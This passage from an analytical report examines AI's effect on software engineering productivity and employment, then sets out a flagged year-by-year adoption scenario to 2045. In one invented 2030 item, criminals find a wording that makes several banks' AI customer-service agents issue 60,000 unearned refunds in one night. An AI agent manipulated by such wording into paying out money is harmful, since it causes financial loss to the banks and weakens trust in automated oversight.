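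Comparisons between exposed and unexposed jobs can miss losses that affect both. If office workers who can't find work start competing for jobs in shops and care homes, young people looking for those jobs may have more trouble getting them. The gap between the two groups would then shrink even though AI had harmed more people.

The main ADP estimates can also leave out jobs lost to new companies, because they follow only firms that existed throughout the period. Suppose a ten-person start-up uses a lot of AI to take most of the business of a firm with a hundred employees. If the older firm closes, it drops out of the sample and its lost jobs aren't counted. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results when they included firms that opened or closed, but few firms in their sample have fewer than ten employees, so a shift towards very small companies could still go largely undetected.

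## Is software engineering an exception?

Software engineers have adopted AI faster than almost any other profession, and at some companies it now writes most of the code, yet the number of software engineers in the United States is still growing. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as strong evidence for their view. They argue that if AI hasn't caused mass layoffs where it is most capable and faces the fewest obstacles, most other professions should be even better protected. The evidence on jobs fits their view reasonably well, but the evidence on speed fits less well, because AI has changed the way many programmers work within a couple of years.

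### Why programmers went first

The obstacles that slow AI down in hospitals and law firms are weaker in software. Nobody needs a licence to write code. Programmers can run automatic tests that catch many errors within seconds, and version control lets them reverse a bad change. An AI system can read the whole program and the record of past changes, although it may not know why a customer wanted a feature.

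Programmers also build the tools they use. If a coding agent (an AI system that edits and tests a program by itself) keeps making the same mistake, a programmer can often write a fix that afternoon, while a nurse with a bad sepsis alarm has to wait for the supplier to fix it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 90% of developers used AI in 2025 and more than 70% used it daily in 2026. By contrast, 13% of all American employees told Gallup they used AI daily. Developers who answer such surveys may be keener on new tools than other developers, but the gap is too large for that to explain.

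### How much of the code AI writes

Several companies publish the share of their code that AI writes. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. When Snap's chief executive cut about 1,000 jobs that April, he said AI wrote 65% of the company's new code. Nobody outside the companies has checked these figures, and both companies had reasons to want high ones, since Anthropic sells a coding agent and Snap was explaining layoffs.

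An independent estimate is much lower. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-generated code and ran it on more than 30 million sets of changes on GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions (small, self-contained pieces of a program) in the United States. The estimate covers only that one language and is older than the companies' figures, so it doesn't show that the companies exaggerate.

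The port of Bun shows how fast the work can go in favourable conditions. Bun runs JavaScript programs and includes other tools for developers. Jarred Sumner began writing it in 2021 in the programming language Zig, and in 2026 he ported it to another language, Rust, in 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that he used an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for much of the work, and that Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025.

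A port is close to an ideal job for AI, because the old program already defines what the new one should do. Nobody has to ask customers what they want, and a programmer can check the new version by comparing its behaviour with the old one's. Sumner reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has run on the Rust version since 17 June, and that it started 10% faster on Linux but hardly anyone noticed any other change. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) looked for evidence of this in his own copy and found a version of Bun newer than the latest release on GitHub, which dated from 12 May. The new code therefore reached Claude Code's users within weeks, but Claude Code, its first big user, belongs to the same company as Bun.

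Software also faces some legal obstacles. Programmers don't need a licence, but the law can still cut off their access to an AI model. In *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely recalls that American export controls had made Fable unavailable when he met Sumner.

### From faster coding to finished software

Early evidence suggested that AI might not help experienced programmers at all. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 developers and 246 tasks, in projects the developers had worked on for an average of five years. According to the abstract, reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, and when it was allowed, developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

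That result is now mainly of historical interest. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. The returning developers were 18% faster with AI and the new ones 4% faster, but both confidence intervals included a slowdown of 9%. METR considers these numbers unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. METR had also cut its pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The missing people and tasks were probably the ones AI helped most, so METR thinks the true speed-up was likely larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a 6% speed-up overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

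He and colleagues could follow developers for much longer, because a software company with several hundred engineers gave them its records. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double their productivity within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer submits for checking before it joins the shared program. The average number merged per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

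Some of that increase might have happened without AI. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change in output among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. This gave their main estimate, that AI had raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. Other methods gave an average gain since adoption of between about 14% and 42%.

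The increase doesn't seem to come from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces to reach the target, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer hours probably explain little of it, because developers worked only about one extra day a month. Their output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and took about nine months to double. Several better models came out in those months, which may explain part of the later gain. If developers were also learning, this supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that adoption takes time, though nine months is much shorter than the decades they expect.

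Code review didn't keep up with code production. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Given written comments by a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that the company reversed did not rise, so quality did not suddenly collapse. But He and colleagues had no data on failures in use or on how hard the code would be to maintain, and such problems can take years to appear. They also consider the company a best case. It did not limit spending on AI tools, and its monthly bill for Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months.

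*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a larger study covering more than 100,000 GitHub developers, tracks the gain further towards the customer. It matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier, and estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

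| What developers produced | Output with all three generations of tools, relative to none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The 30% increase in releases is a better measure of what users might receive than the 180% increase in commits, the figure that tends to make headlines. The number of lines is the least useful measure, because AI often writes longer code to do the same thing.

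Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for the people who have to turn it into something useful. Their estimates imply roughly this formula for one stage, if A is the factor by which the previous stage's output grows and human effort stays the same:

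growth factor = (0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The next stage produces about 1.59 times as much whether A is 10 or infinite. The gain shrinks at each later stage, so with five steps from lines of code to releases, even unlimited code would increase releases by only about 9%. Autocomplete had already increased them by about 10%.

The model is highly simplified, as its developers say, but it implies that agents could hardly have increased releases beyond what autocomplete achieved if they had only made writing code faster. Agents did increase releases further, which suggests that they also help with later stages. Demirer and colleagues also interpret the evidence this way, and expect the gap between code and finished software to narrow as AI takes on more of those stages.

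More app releases haven't yet led to more use. The number of new iPhone and iPad apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of each month's new apps in their first three months didn't rise. The share of new apps that received fewer than ten ratings in that time grew from 79% to 86%. MIT Sloan likewise reports no matching increase in downloads or reviews. Many of the extra apps may be bad, or people may have no time for more apps. But the data leave out software that companies make for themselves, such as a program that saves an accounts department two days a month, and most of the benefit could be there.

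### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor explain these results by dividing software work into three layers, of which AI mainly shortens the second, execution. People first decide what to build, including working out what users need and what the law allows. They then execute the decision by designing and writing the program. Finally, they deliver it by testing it, fitting it into other systems, maintaining it and answering for its failures. Programmers move back and forth between the layers, and all three require a deep understanding of the program and the business it serves.

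Suppose a shop wants its website to accept returns. An agent might write the code in an hour, but someone has to decide whether customers can return sale items, who pays the postage and what happens if the parcel never arrives. Someone also has to check that refunds reach the right accounts and fix the ones that don't.

A 2019 paper that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding, depending on the study. In his keynote, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan guessed that execution was about a third of the work. If so, and if the rest took as long as before, making execution instantaneous would let a developer do at most 1.5 times as much. The argument depends heavily on this share, which is not well known; the limit would be 1.1 times at 9% and about 2.6 times at 61%.

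The main estimate from He and colleagues, 1.46 times, is very close to 1.5, the limit if execution is a third of the work and nothing else becomes faster. That may be a coincidence, since pull requests measure only part of a developer's work. Developers with nine months' experience of AI had roughly doubled their output, which was more than the limit allows, but AI had also taken over much of the reviewing at this company.

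Narayanan and Kapoor also use the results of Demirer and colleagues, but they seem to combine figures for different sets of tools. They say that agents increased lines of code eightfold and releases by 30%. The eightfold increase seems to be for agents that work alongside a programmer, which increased releases by only 20%. The 30% is for all three generations of tools, which together increased lines of code 17-fold. The correct pairs show a larger gap between code and releases, so the mistake doesn't weaken their argument.

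Their other evidence comes from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between developers and coding agents. Only 44% of the code that agents wrote ended up in the changes developers saved. Developers asked for help understanding existing code 19% of the time and for new code 13% of the time. Code that agents wrote without anyone supervising or checking it introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of human-written code. The developers had volunteered to have their conversations recorded, so they may not be typical, but these numbers help explain why companies still want engineers.

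### Could agents take over the rest?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that better AI won't make the outer layers thinner. Once AI can make a certain decision well, every competitor can use AI to make it equally well, so companies will compete on harder decisions that still need people. Software keeps getting more complicated, so they see no end to this process. They also argue that someone has to be accountable for delivery, and that society can insist on this through law and shared norms even if AI becomes technically able to do the work.

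Their argument about decisions explains why some human judgement would stay valuable, but not why it would need as many people. A company that once had 50 engineers deciding how each feature should work might later need only five to decide which products to make. The argument also depends on there always being harder decisions that people make better than AI. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, says nobody has given a reason to think any particular human task is impossible for AI to learn, including managing other AI systems. Developers could pay people to record themselves doing a task and train the next model on the recordings.

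Acemoglu's doubt about professional work also applies to software engineering, because records rarely show which decisions turned out well. A company may need two years to learn that it built the wrong product, and its staff may then disagree about why. This is a good reason to expect AI to change decisions about what to build more slowly than it changes coding, but not to expect that AI will remain unable to make them.

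Willison, who largely agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, writes that AI already helps him decide and verify. He thinks his remaining value lies in how deeply he understands the problem and the solution his agents are building. So the three layers may describe what people are responsible for better than they describe what AI can't do.

Their case looks weakest at the delivery layer. They write that today's AI is so unreliable that shipping important code without fully testing and understanding it would threaten a company's existence. Yet at the company He and colleagues studied, about a third of the pull requests had no human review, and reviewers approved many of the others without comment. The unreviewed changes may have been minor, and AI had checked most of them. Still, the company had more code than its reviewers could read, and it handed over much of the checking without waiting for a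 law or a new theory of accountability.

Narayanan and Kapoor had warned of this kind of failure in their original essay. The audits, monitoring and automatic limits they prefer could keep the company in control, but these measures could also let one engineer answer for far more code than before. Keeping a person accountable therefore guarantees at least one job, but not necessarily as many as there are now.

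### Developers' jobs

Employment of software engineers in the United States has kept growing since ChatGPT appeared. But Narayanan and Kapoor cite Federal Reserve economists who estimate that it has grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. After three years, that would leave roughly 9% fewer jobs than there would have been otherwise. The estimate depends on how well the economists guessed what would have happened without AI. It also leaves out self-employed developers, whose number may have grown because AI makes it easier to start a business. The economists defined the occupation by skills and included many people who aren't called software engineers.

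New York's layoff notices show little sign of AI replacing people. In the first full year after the state added a question about automation to the form, more than 160 companies filed notices and none ticked the box. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had ticked it, and its 46 affected workers were about 0.2% of the roughly 25,000 people covered by the notices. Companies may be under-reporting, and the notices don't cover firms that hire less instead of laying people off. Narayanan and Kapoor think firms have good reason to prefer hiring less, because dismissing people is expensive and loses knowledge.

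Another survey they cite, of more than 1,000 executives around the world, found that 21% had already made large job cuts in anticipation of AI, while only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they were using.

A stable total can also hide large changes in who gets the jobs. Haldar notes that openings for engineers can increase while junior employment falls, because openings reflect companies' plans rather than what they have already done. Srinivasa Desikan (2026), in *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires*, argues that the developers who benefit from AI tend to be senior and live in rich countries. He and colleagues found no clear difference between levels of engineer in how much AI increased output. If senior engineers do gain more, this may be because employers value their judgement more rather than because the tools work better for them.

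For more than two decades, the American government has counted programmers, who mostly implement designs, separately from software engineers. Programmers earn much less than software engineers, and their numbers have been shrinking. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as speeding up a decline that was already under way. That decline is a warning for any occupation that consists mostly of implementing designs, even if the broader profession does well.

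### Should other professions expect the same?

Narayanan and Kapoor infer that AI will spread more slowly in professions with stronger legal and practical barriers, and that those professions will therefore lose fewer jobs. The evidence from software supports the first claim better than the second.

Even at a company with nearly ideal conditions, AI increased output by about 44% in projects started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance. The newer projects also used more modern technology, so He and colleagues couldn't tell whether age itself explained the difference. But a typical hospital, bank or tax office is probably more like the older projects. Its records are scattered among systems that few people fully understand, and it has no equivalent of a software test that runs in seconds.

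Jobs depend on demand as well as on barriers. Suppose AI lets each developer produce 30% more finished software. If demand for software stays the same, companies need about 23% fewer developers. If demand grows 30%, they need the same number, and if it grows 50%, they need about 15% more. Narayanan and Kapoor expect demand to grow a lot, because falling costs make it worth writing programs that nobody would have paid for before. Historically, employment of programmers has grown as each new tool made them more productive.

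The same authors use farming as the opposite case. People can eat only so much, so when machines made food cheaper to produce, farms needed far fewer workers. Some office work probably resembles farming more than software. A firm with 200 employees needs 200 payslips a month however cheap they become. Barriers might protect payroll clerks for years, but the clerks could then lose a larger share of their jobs than programmers did, because demand for payslips wouldn't grow to absorb the time saved. In his keynote, Narayanan mentions radiologists, bank tellers and lawyers as workers for whom demand grew or could grow. These examples show that demand can grow in protected professions, but not that it usually does.

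Software engineering is therefore a fairly good early indicator of how AI can change the way a task is done, but a poor indicator of how many people will still do it. It may also change other professions. An accountant whose firm won't buy a new system can ask a coding agent for a small program that matches invoices to payments. If millions of people do this, these professions will adopt AI partly through software made for a single office, without waiting for a supplier to understand their work.

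Narayanan says that the slowest stage, in which organisations rebuild themselves around the technology, has not really started even in software. He is right if the standard is the future he imagines, in which companies make most of their own programs and software companies hardly exist. But a company that moved most of its code reviews to AI within a year has begun to reorganise, even though no one yet knows what the industry will eventually look like.

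The growth in developers' jobs can't show that AI spreads slowly, because developers have adopted it quickly. The job growth could mean that human work still limits how much software gets finished, that customers want more software, or both. Employment figures alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. If demand is the main reason, the price of comparable software should be falling while companies buy or build much more of it. If the need for human work is the main reason, software releases should continue to lag far behind code production even as agents improve.

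## What would it look like year by year?

None of the dated scenarios described earlier combines very capable AI with slow adoption. In Implement Consulting Group's scenario, for example, AI improves linearly while its use spreads fast. The scenario below, assembled for this report from the evidence on adoption, growth, jobs and software, does combine them. It is an illustration rather than anyone's forecast. Its dates and numbers let readers say exactly where it looks wrong, though Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such scenarios are worth writing at all.

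The scenario assumes that AI keeps improving, that no strong AGI arrives before the end of 2045, and that obstacles to adoption fall sector by sector, starting where mistakes do little harm and nobody needs a licence. It leaves out wars, pandemics and depressions because nobody can predict when they would happen.

The assumption about strong AGI is the weakest. In their joint statement in Asterisk, the two teams agreed only about the years up to early 2029. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave median forecasts for strong AGI between 2030 and 2035, so they would expect the scenario to fail before its halfway point. Even Narayanan and Kapoor think the end of a gradual path to strong AGI is too far off to predict.

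In the yearly accounts, (D) marks statements based on data, including projections of current trends and laws already passed. (A) marks historical analogies, and (I) marks invented details.

### The adoption arithmetic

The Census Bureau found that about 18% of American firms used AI in November 2025 and about 22% at the end of July 2026. If every firm eventually adopts AI and adoption follows a logistic curve, the ratio of users to non-users grows by the same factor every year. That ratio rose from 0.22 (18/82) to 0.28 (22/78), which is 28% in eight months or about 46% a year. At that rate, half of firms would use AI around the end of 2029, when the ratio reaches 1, and four in five around mid-2033, when it reaches 4.

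Two points can't determine this curve, because a small change in either one moves the dates by years. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reproduces the full Census series, which reached 24.6% on 4 October 2026. The table shows the results of drawing the curve through different pairs of surveys.

| Surveys used | Half of firms | Four in five firms |
|---|---|---|
| 18% (November 2025) and 22% (end of July 2026) | End of 2029 | Mid-2033 |
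| 17.3% (16 November 2025) and 21.5% (12 July 2026) | Late summer 2029 | Early 2033 |
| 17.3% (16 November 2025) and 24.6% (4 October 2026) | End of 2028 | Autumn 2031 |
| 17.5% (8 February 2026) and 24.6% (4 October 2026) | Mid-2028 | Summer 2030 |

Every row also assumes a ceiling of 100% on adoption. If the ceiling were 60%, adoption in the third row would be about 36% at the end of 2027 instead of 38%. That difference would be too small to detect in a noisy survey, but adoption would never reach 80%.

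The Bureau also broadened its survey question in November 2025, from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any business function. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6*, it draws a new sample of businesses every year and stopped collecting answers from the previous one on 26 July 2026. Some of the jump since that date may come from asking different businesses.

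Then, on 19 October, the Bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI" (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence". In the first survey with the new wording, the share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9% and the share answering "yes" fell slightly to 24.2%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Nobody has established that the wording caused these changes, and the share answering "yes" rose to 25.0% two weeks later.

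The share of firms using AI is also a poor measure of how much work AI does. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 40.7% used AI in the surveys up to early October, compared with 21% to 24% of firms with fewer than 50. Surveys that weight firms by number of employees give much higher figures. *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* (Brown, 2026) cites an Atlanta Fed survey that put adoption at 78% in late 2025, when the Census figure was 18%. By the Atlanta Fed's measure, the adoption curve is already most of the way up, although the economy has changed little.

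Health care shows the same problem. In the October survey, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI, more than the average for all firms, even though medicine faces some of the strongest obstacles to adoption. The survey counts a clinic as a user even if it only transcribes notes with AI, so the sectors that are slow to use AI for important decisions in the scenario may still adopt it quickly for paperwork.

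Intensity of use should therefore lag well behind the logistic curve. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. In a Goldman Sachs survey of small businesses, 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to the Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). The respondents were alumni of a Goldman training programme, so they are probably keener on AI than most owners.

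Americans used AI in 6.3% of their working hours in mid-2026. That share will reach about 13% at the end of 2030 if it keeps growing by about 1.5 percentage points a year, as it has since late 2024, or about 23% if it keeps growing by a third each year. The scenario uses a figure between the two, 17%.

| End of | Firms using AI | Working hours in which people use AI | Extra growth in output per hour, in points a year |
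|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 35% | 9% | 0.1 |
| 2028 | 45% | 11% | 0.2 |
| 2029 | 55% | 14% | 0.3 |
| 2030 | 65% | 17% | 0.3 |
| 2035 | 85% | 30% | 0.4 (average for 2031–2035) |
| 2045 | 95% | 50% | 0.8 (average for 2036–2045) |

The adoption figures to 2030 lie between the first and third curves in the earlier table, and the later ones are invented. If output per hour would grow by 1.8% a year without AI, AI would make it just under 1% higher at the end of 2030, about 3% higher in 2035 and about 11% higher in 2045. The first two figures are within the range of the modest growth forecasts, but the third is above that range and is based on an analogy with computers.

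### Laws already on the calendar

The least speculative events in the scenario are laws that have already passed. Most of their dates come from Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

| Date | Law | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act | Large AI developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
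| 1 January 2027 | Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus independent audits |
| 1 January 2027 | California's rules on automated decisions | Companies offer safeguards when software replaces human judgement in fields such as hiring, lending and health care |
| 1 January 2027 | Colorado's SB 26-189 | Companies give notice, explain bad outcomes within 30 days and offer human review |
| 1 June 2027 | New York's law on chatbots and minors | Operators avoid manipulative or deceptively humanlike responses |
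| 2 December 2027 | EU AI Act | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply |
| 2 August 2028 | EU AI Act | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products apply |

The New York and Illinois laws that start in January will probably do little to slow adoption, because they regulate developers. New York's RAISE Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A firm that only buys an AI application normally has no obligations. The fines, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, are not large for developers of that size.

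The Colorado and California laws apply to ordinary employers. Under Colorado's regulations, a hiring manager who mostly interviews the applicants an AI ranks highest may be covered, even though she makes the final choice. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) gives this example and warns that recruiters and managers may use publicly available AI tools on their own initiative. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) explains that a rejected applicant can ask for a review by a trained person who has the authority to overrule the system and doesn't defer to it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect human reviewers to drift into approving whatever the machine suggests, and these reviews will test that prediction.

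Colorado may start enforcing its AI law late. A federal court has barred the state's Attorney General from acting on violations that occur before the court rules on a request to block the law, or within 14 days after that ruling. The plaintiff has 28 days from the adoption of the final regulations to make the request.

Congress could also change the timeline. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, and that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would limit what states can require of AI developers. But it would preserve state rules for companies that use AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), and one of its sponsors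 now wants stronger state laws on developers to survive too. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes a Utah legislator who objects to a three-year limit on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

### 2027

Coding agents sometimes finish projects that would take a person weeks (D). The Government Office for Science reported early signs of this in 2026. The agents still occasionally make mistakes that no competent employee would, so few firms let them work for a week without checking (I). Software, marketing and customer service lead in adopting AI (D). Hospitals, courts and banks use it for notes and drafts but rarely for diagnoses, rulings or loan decisions (D).

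The ordinary workplace in this story is an invented building-supplies distributor near Denver with 120 employees. About a third of American firms its size used AI in autumn 2026. When the distributor advertises for an accounts clerk, 300 people apply and the office manager has an AI tool rank them. Because of the new law, she posts a notice on the company's website and sends rejected applicants an explanation. One of them asks for a human review, which takes 40 minutes and upholds the rejection.

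The distributor hires one clerk where it would once have hired two, and nobody loses a job as a result. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* describes a survey in which small firms were already about four times as likely to skip a hire as to lay someone off because of AI (D). The employment gap between young people in exposed and unexposed jobs widens from 19% in mid-2026 to 22% (D).

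That summer, rejected applicants compare their explanations online and discover that a ranking tool used by several hundred employers marks down anyone who has taken a year off work (I). The supplier corrects the fault within a week, but the Attorney General can't act until the court rules (I). New York receives its first quarterly risk summaries from the large developers (D), and few people outside the industry read them (I). AI adds 0.1 percentage points to productivity growth, too little to see in the statistics (D).

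### 2028

AI systems beat human experts on nearly every benchmark that developers cited in 2025, an outcome both teams behind the joint statement considered possible (D). Bookkeeping and insurance claims join the fields that lead in AI use (I). Nursing homes remain far behind, as in 2026, when they used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care (D).

At the distributor, an agent starts matching supplier invoices to delivery notes and paying those under $2,000. In the first month it refers 40% of them to the clerk, because only she knows which suppliers bill twice in December or round up their pallets. By the end of the year it refers 15%, and she spends less time typing and more on the phone.

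Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives, who expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years and raise productivity by 1.4%. An employment cut of that size across American firms by the end of 2028 would mean roughly a million fewer jobs, mostly because firms hired fewer people. The scenario assumes smaller effects on both employment and productivity, since these executives had seen so little effect from AI in the previous three years, and it adds 0.2 points to productivity growth (D).

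One Friday the maker of a bookkeeping program updates its AI model, and by Monday the program has charged the wrong sales tax for 9,000 businesses (I). No business loses much, but the claims all arrive together. At the next renewal, insurers exclude AI errors from their standard policies. They then sell separate cover to firms that check a sample of transactions by hand (I), and the distributor buys it.

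In August, the EU's rules for AI in regulated products take effect (D). In the first full round of independent audits under Illinois's law, auditors find that the developers followed their own safety frameworks, but a hospital or bank can't learn from the audits how often the models fail in its own work (I). During the presidential campaign, candidates argue about data centres and graduate jobs (I). Congress passes a law that sets minimum duties for developers and lets states require more (I).

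### 2029

An agent booking a flight on an ordinary airline website gets it right 98 times in 100 (I). People use agents to book holidays and check the confirmation themselves. Companies want better than 98% before they let an agent move money, so they put most of their effort into limits, logs and spot checks rather than buying more capable models (I). Retail banks and accountants now lead adoption outside the software industry (I).

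Three more states let approved AI services help people answer debt claims, much as Arizona and Utah opened their legal markets earlier (A). Lawyers object, and one of the three states tightens its rules again within eighteen months (A). Far more defendants appear in court, so judges fall further behind (I).

The distributor's agent can now negotiate delivery dates with its suppliers' agents. The obstacle is a dispute inside the company between purchasing and accounts, which both claim the right to approve credit notes. The managing director takes six months to decide between them, and better AI would not have sped up the decision.

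A hospital group installs a new sepsis alarm and copies the setting from a larger group in another state. The alarm misses patients whom a locally chosen setting would have caught, and two of them die (I). Researchers had found in 2026 that the right setting varied widely between hospitals (D). Regulators respond by requiring a trial at each hospital before anyone relies on such an alarm, which delays hundreds of installations by about a year (I). At firms everywhere, the number of people using AI is still growing faster than the number of things they use it for, and AI contributes 0.3 percentage points to growth (D).

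### 2030

On most days AI could do nearly all the routine tasks in an office job, but someone has to tell it when the rules change (I). Roughly two-thirds of firms use it, and people use it in about 17% of their working hours (D). Employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI is about the same as in 2026 (I).

The gap for young workers has reached 25% (D). Employers begin to regret hiring so few beginners in the mid-2020s, because they now struggle to find people with five years' experience. Hospitals face this shortage early, among their medical coders (D). Some large firms start paid traineeships in which people do the work by hand for six months before they supervise an AI system (I). The Denver clerk is promoted to run purchasing and accounts together, and the company takes on its first trainee in three years.

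Criminals find a wording that gets several banks' AI customer-service agents to refund fees nobody paid (I). The agents issue 60,000 of these refunds in one night, whereas a human clerk might have been fooled once. The banks' regulator then requires an automatic halt when refunds rise too fast, similar to the trading halts that followed the Flash Crash of 2010 (A).

Official productivity growth is about 2.1%, of which AI accounts for 0.3 points (D). Economists still argue over whether to credit AI with any of it (I).

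### 2031 to 2035

Developers solve much of the memory problem. AI systems now retain corrections and learn the habits of a workplace in weeks (I). They can pick up unwritten knowledge, which removes one of the main obstacles to adoption and makes small firms worth serving without a visiting engineer. This also brings AI close enough to strong AGI to strain the scenario, which remains plausible only if the systems still fail when a job changes in ways they haven't met.

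By the end of 2032, more than half of organisations say they have fundamentally redesigned their work around AI, up from roughly a quarter in 2026 (I). Insurers, with several years of claims to study, lower their prices (I). By 2033, most doctors consult AI about difficult diagnoses, after which ignoring a correct AI warning becomes a legal risk and the remaining doctors quickly start doing the same (I). Courts, benefit offices and air traffic control still lag (A).

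When its warehouse lease ends in 2034, the distributor moves to a building designed for automatic picking, with half the office space. Factory owners similarly gained most from electricity when they put up new buildings (A). The distributor has 110 employees, having replaced only some of those who retired, and sells 30% more than in 2027. Across the economy, AI adds 0.4 percentage points a year to growth (D).

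The failure people remember is a two-day outage at a large AI provider. Orders, payrolls and appointments stop at thousands of companies whose remaining staff have never done them by hand (I). Governments then require hospitals, banks and utilities to rehearse working without AI once a year (I). The distributor isn't covered by the rule but holds a drill anyway, and it goes badly.

### 2036 to 2045

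The economy changes noticeably in this period. America's computer-led productivity boom began in the mid-1990s, about 14 years after IBM released its personal computer. The same delay after ChatGPT's release would start an AI boom in late 2036 (A). Electricity's delay was nearly 40 years, which would put the boom in the 2060s. The scenario uses the computer delay because most firms don't need new buildings to use AI. It assumes that AI raises annual growth by 0.8 percentage points, somewhat less than computers did (A).

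AI is better than people at most of the office tasks that existed in 2026 (I). People spend their time deciding what to make, settling disputes, checking results and doing jobs that didn't exist in 2026 (A). Much of the growth comes from new companies and new products, as it did with radio after electrification, and the leading industries have no name today (A). A new air traffic control system enters service in 2041, after two cancelled attempts (I). Judges use AI to prepare nearly every case but still sign the rulings (I).

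A company founded in 2033 with 25 employees has taken a third of the distributor's customers. The distributor has shrunk to 80 people, who mostly visit building sites, advise customers and decide what to stock. It hires beginners again, because its customers want to talk to someone who has seen the site. Nationally, the employment gap for young people closes, but some of those who couldn't start a career in the 2020s permanently earn less as a result (I).

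The typical failure is now harder to see. A state benefits office wrongly rejects one eligible claim in 200 for three years, and each person affected assumes the decision was correct (I). A manual audit exposes the error. Legislators then require every agency to have people redecide a random sample of cases from scratch and to publish any disagreements with the original decisions (I).

### Five ways to tell that it is wrong

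Three of the following observations would mean that events were moving faster than the scenario describes, and two would mean that they were moving slower. The thresholds allow for ordinary survey error.

| Date | Observation | Figure in the scenario | Events are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2028 | Americans use AI in more than 20% of working hours | About 10% | Faster |
| End of 2029 | At eight or more of ten ordinary firms, AI learns an unfamiliar office job as quickly and dependably as a good new employee | At most two firms | Faster |
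| Any two years before the end of 2030 | Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations falls by 10% without a recession | Little change | Faster |
| End of 2029 | Fewer than 35% of firms in the Census survey use AI | 55% | Slower |
| End of 2032 | Fewer than a third of organisations have fundamentally redesigned their work around AI | More than half | Slower |

The trial at ten firms matters most, because success would suggest that strong AGI was close and that the scenario's forecasts for every later year were worthless. Somebody would have to organise it, with jobs the developers hadn't seen and the same training for the AI as for a person. The hours figure still leaves out agents that work unattended. The Census figure might drop because firms don't know what "Super Intelligence" means, so a low reading should count only if surveys of workers are flat too. If firms still haven't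 redesigned their work by the end of 2032, the scenario's post-2036 boom would have to be delayed by at least as many years as the reorganisation.

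## Where would slow diffusion lead in the end?

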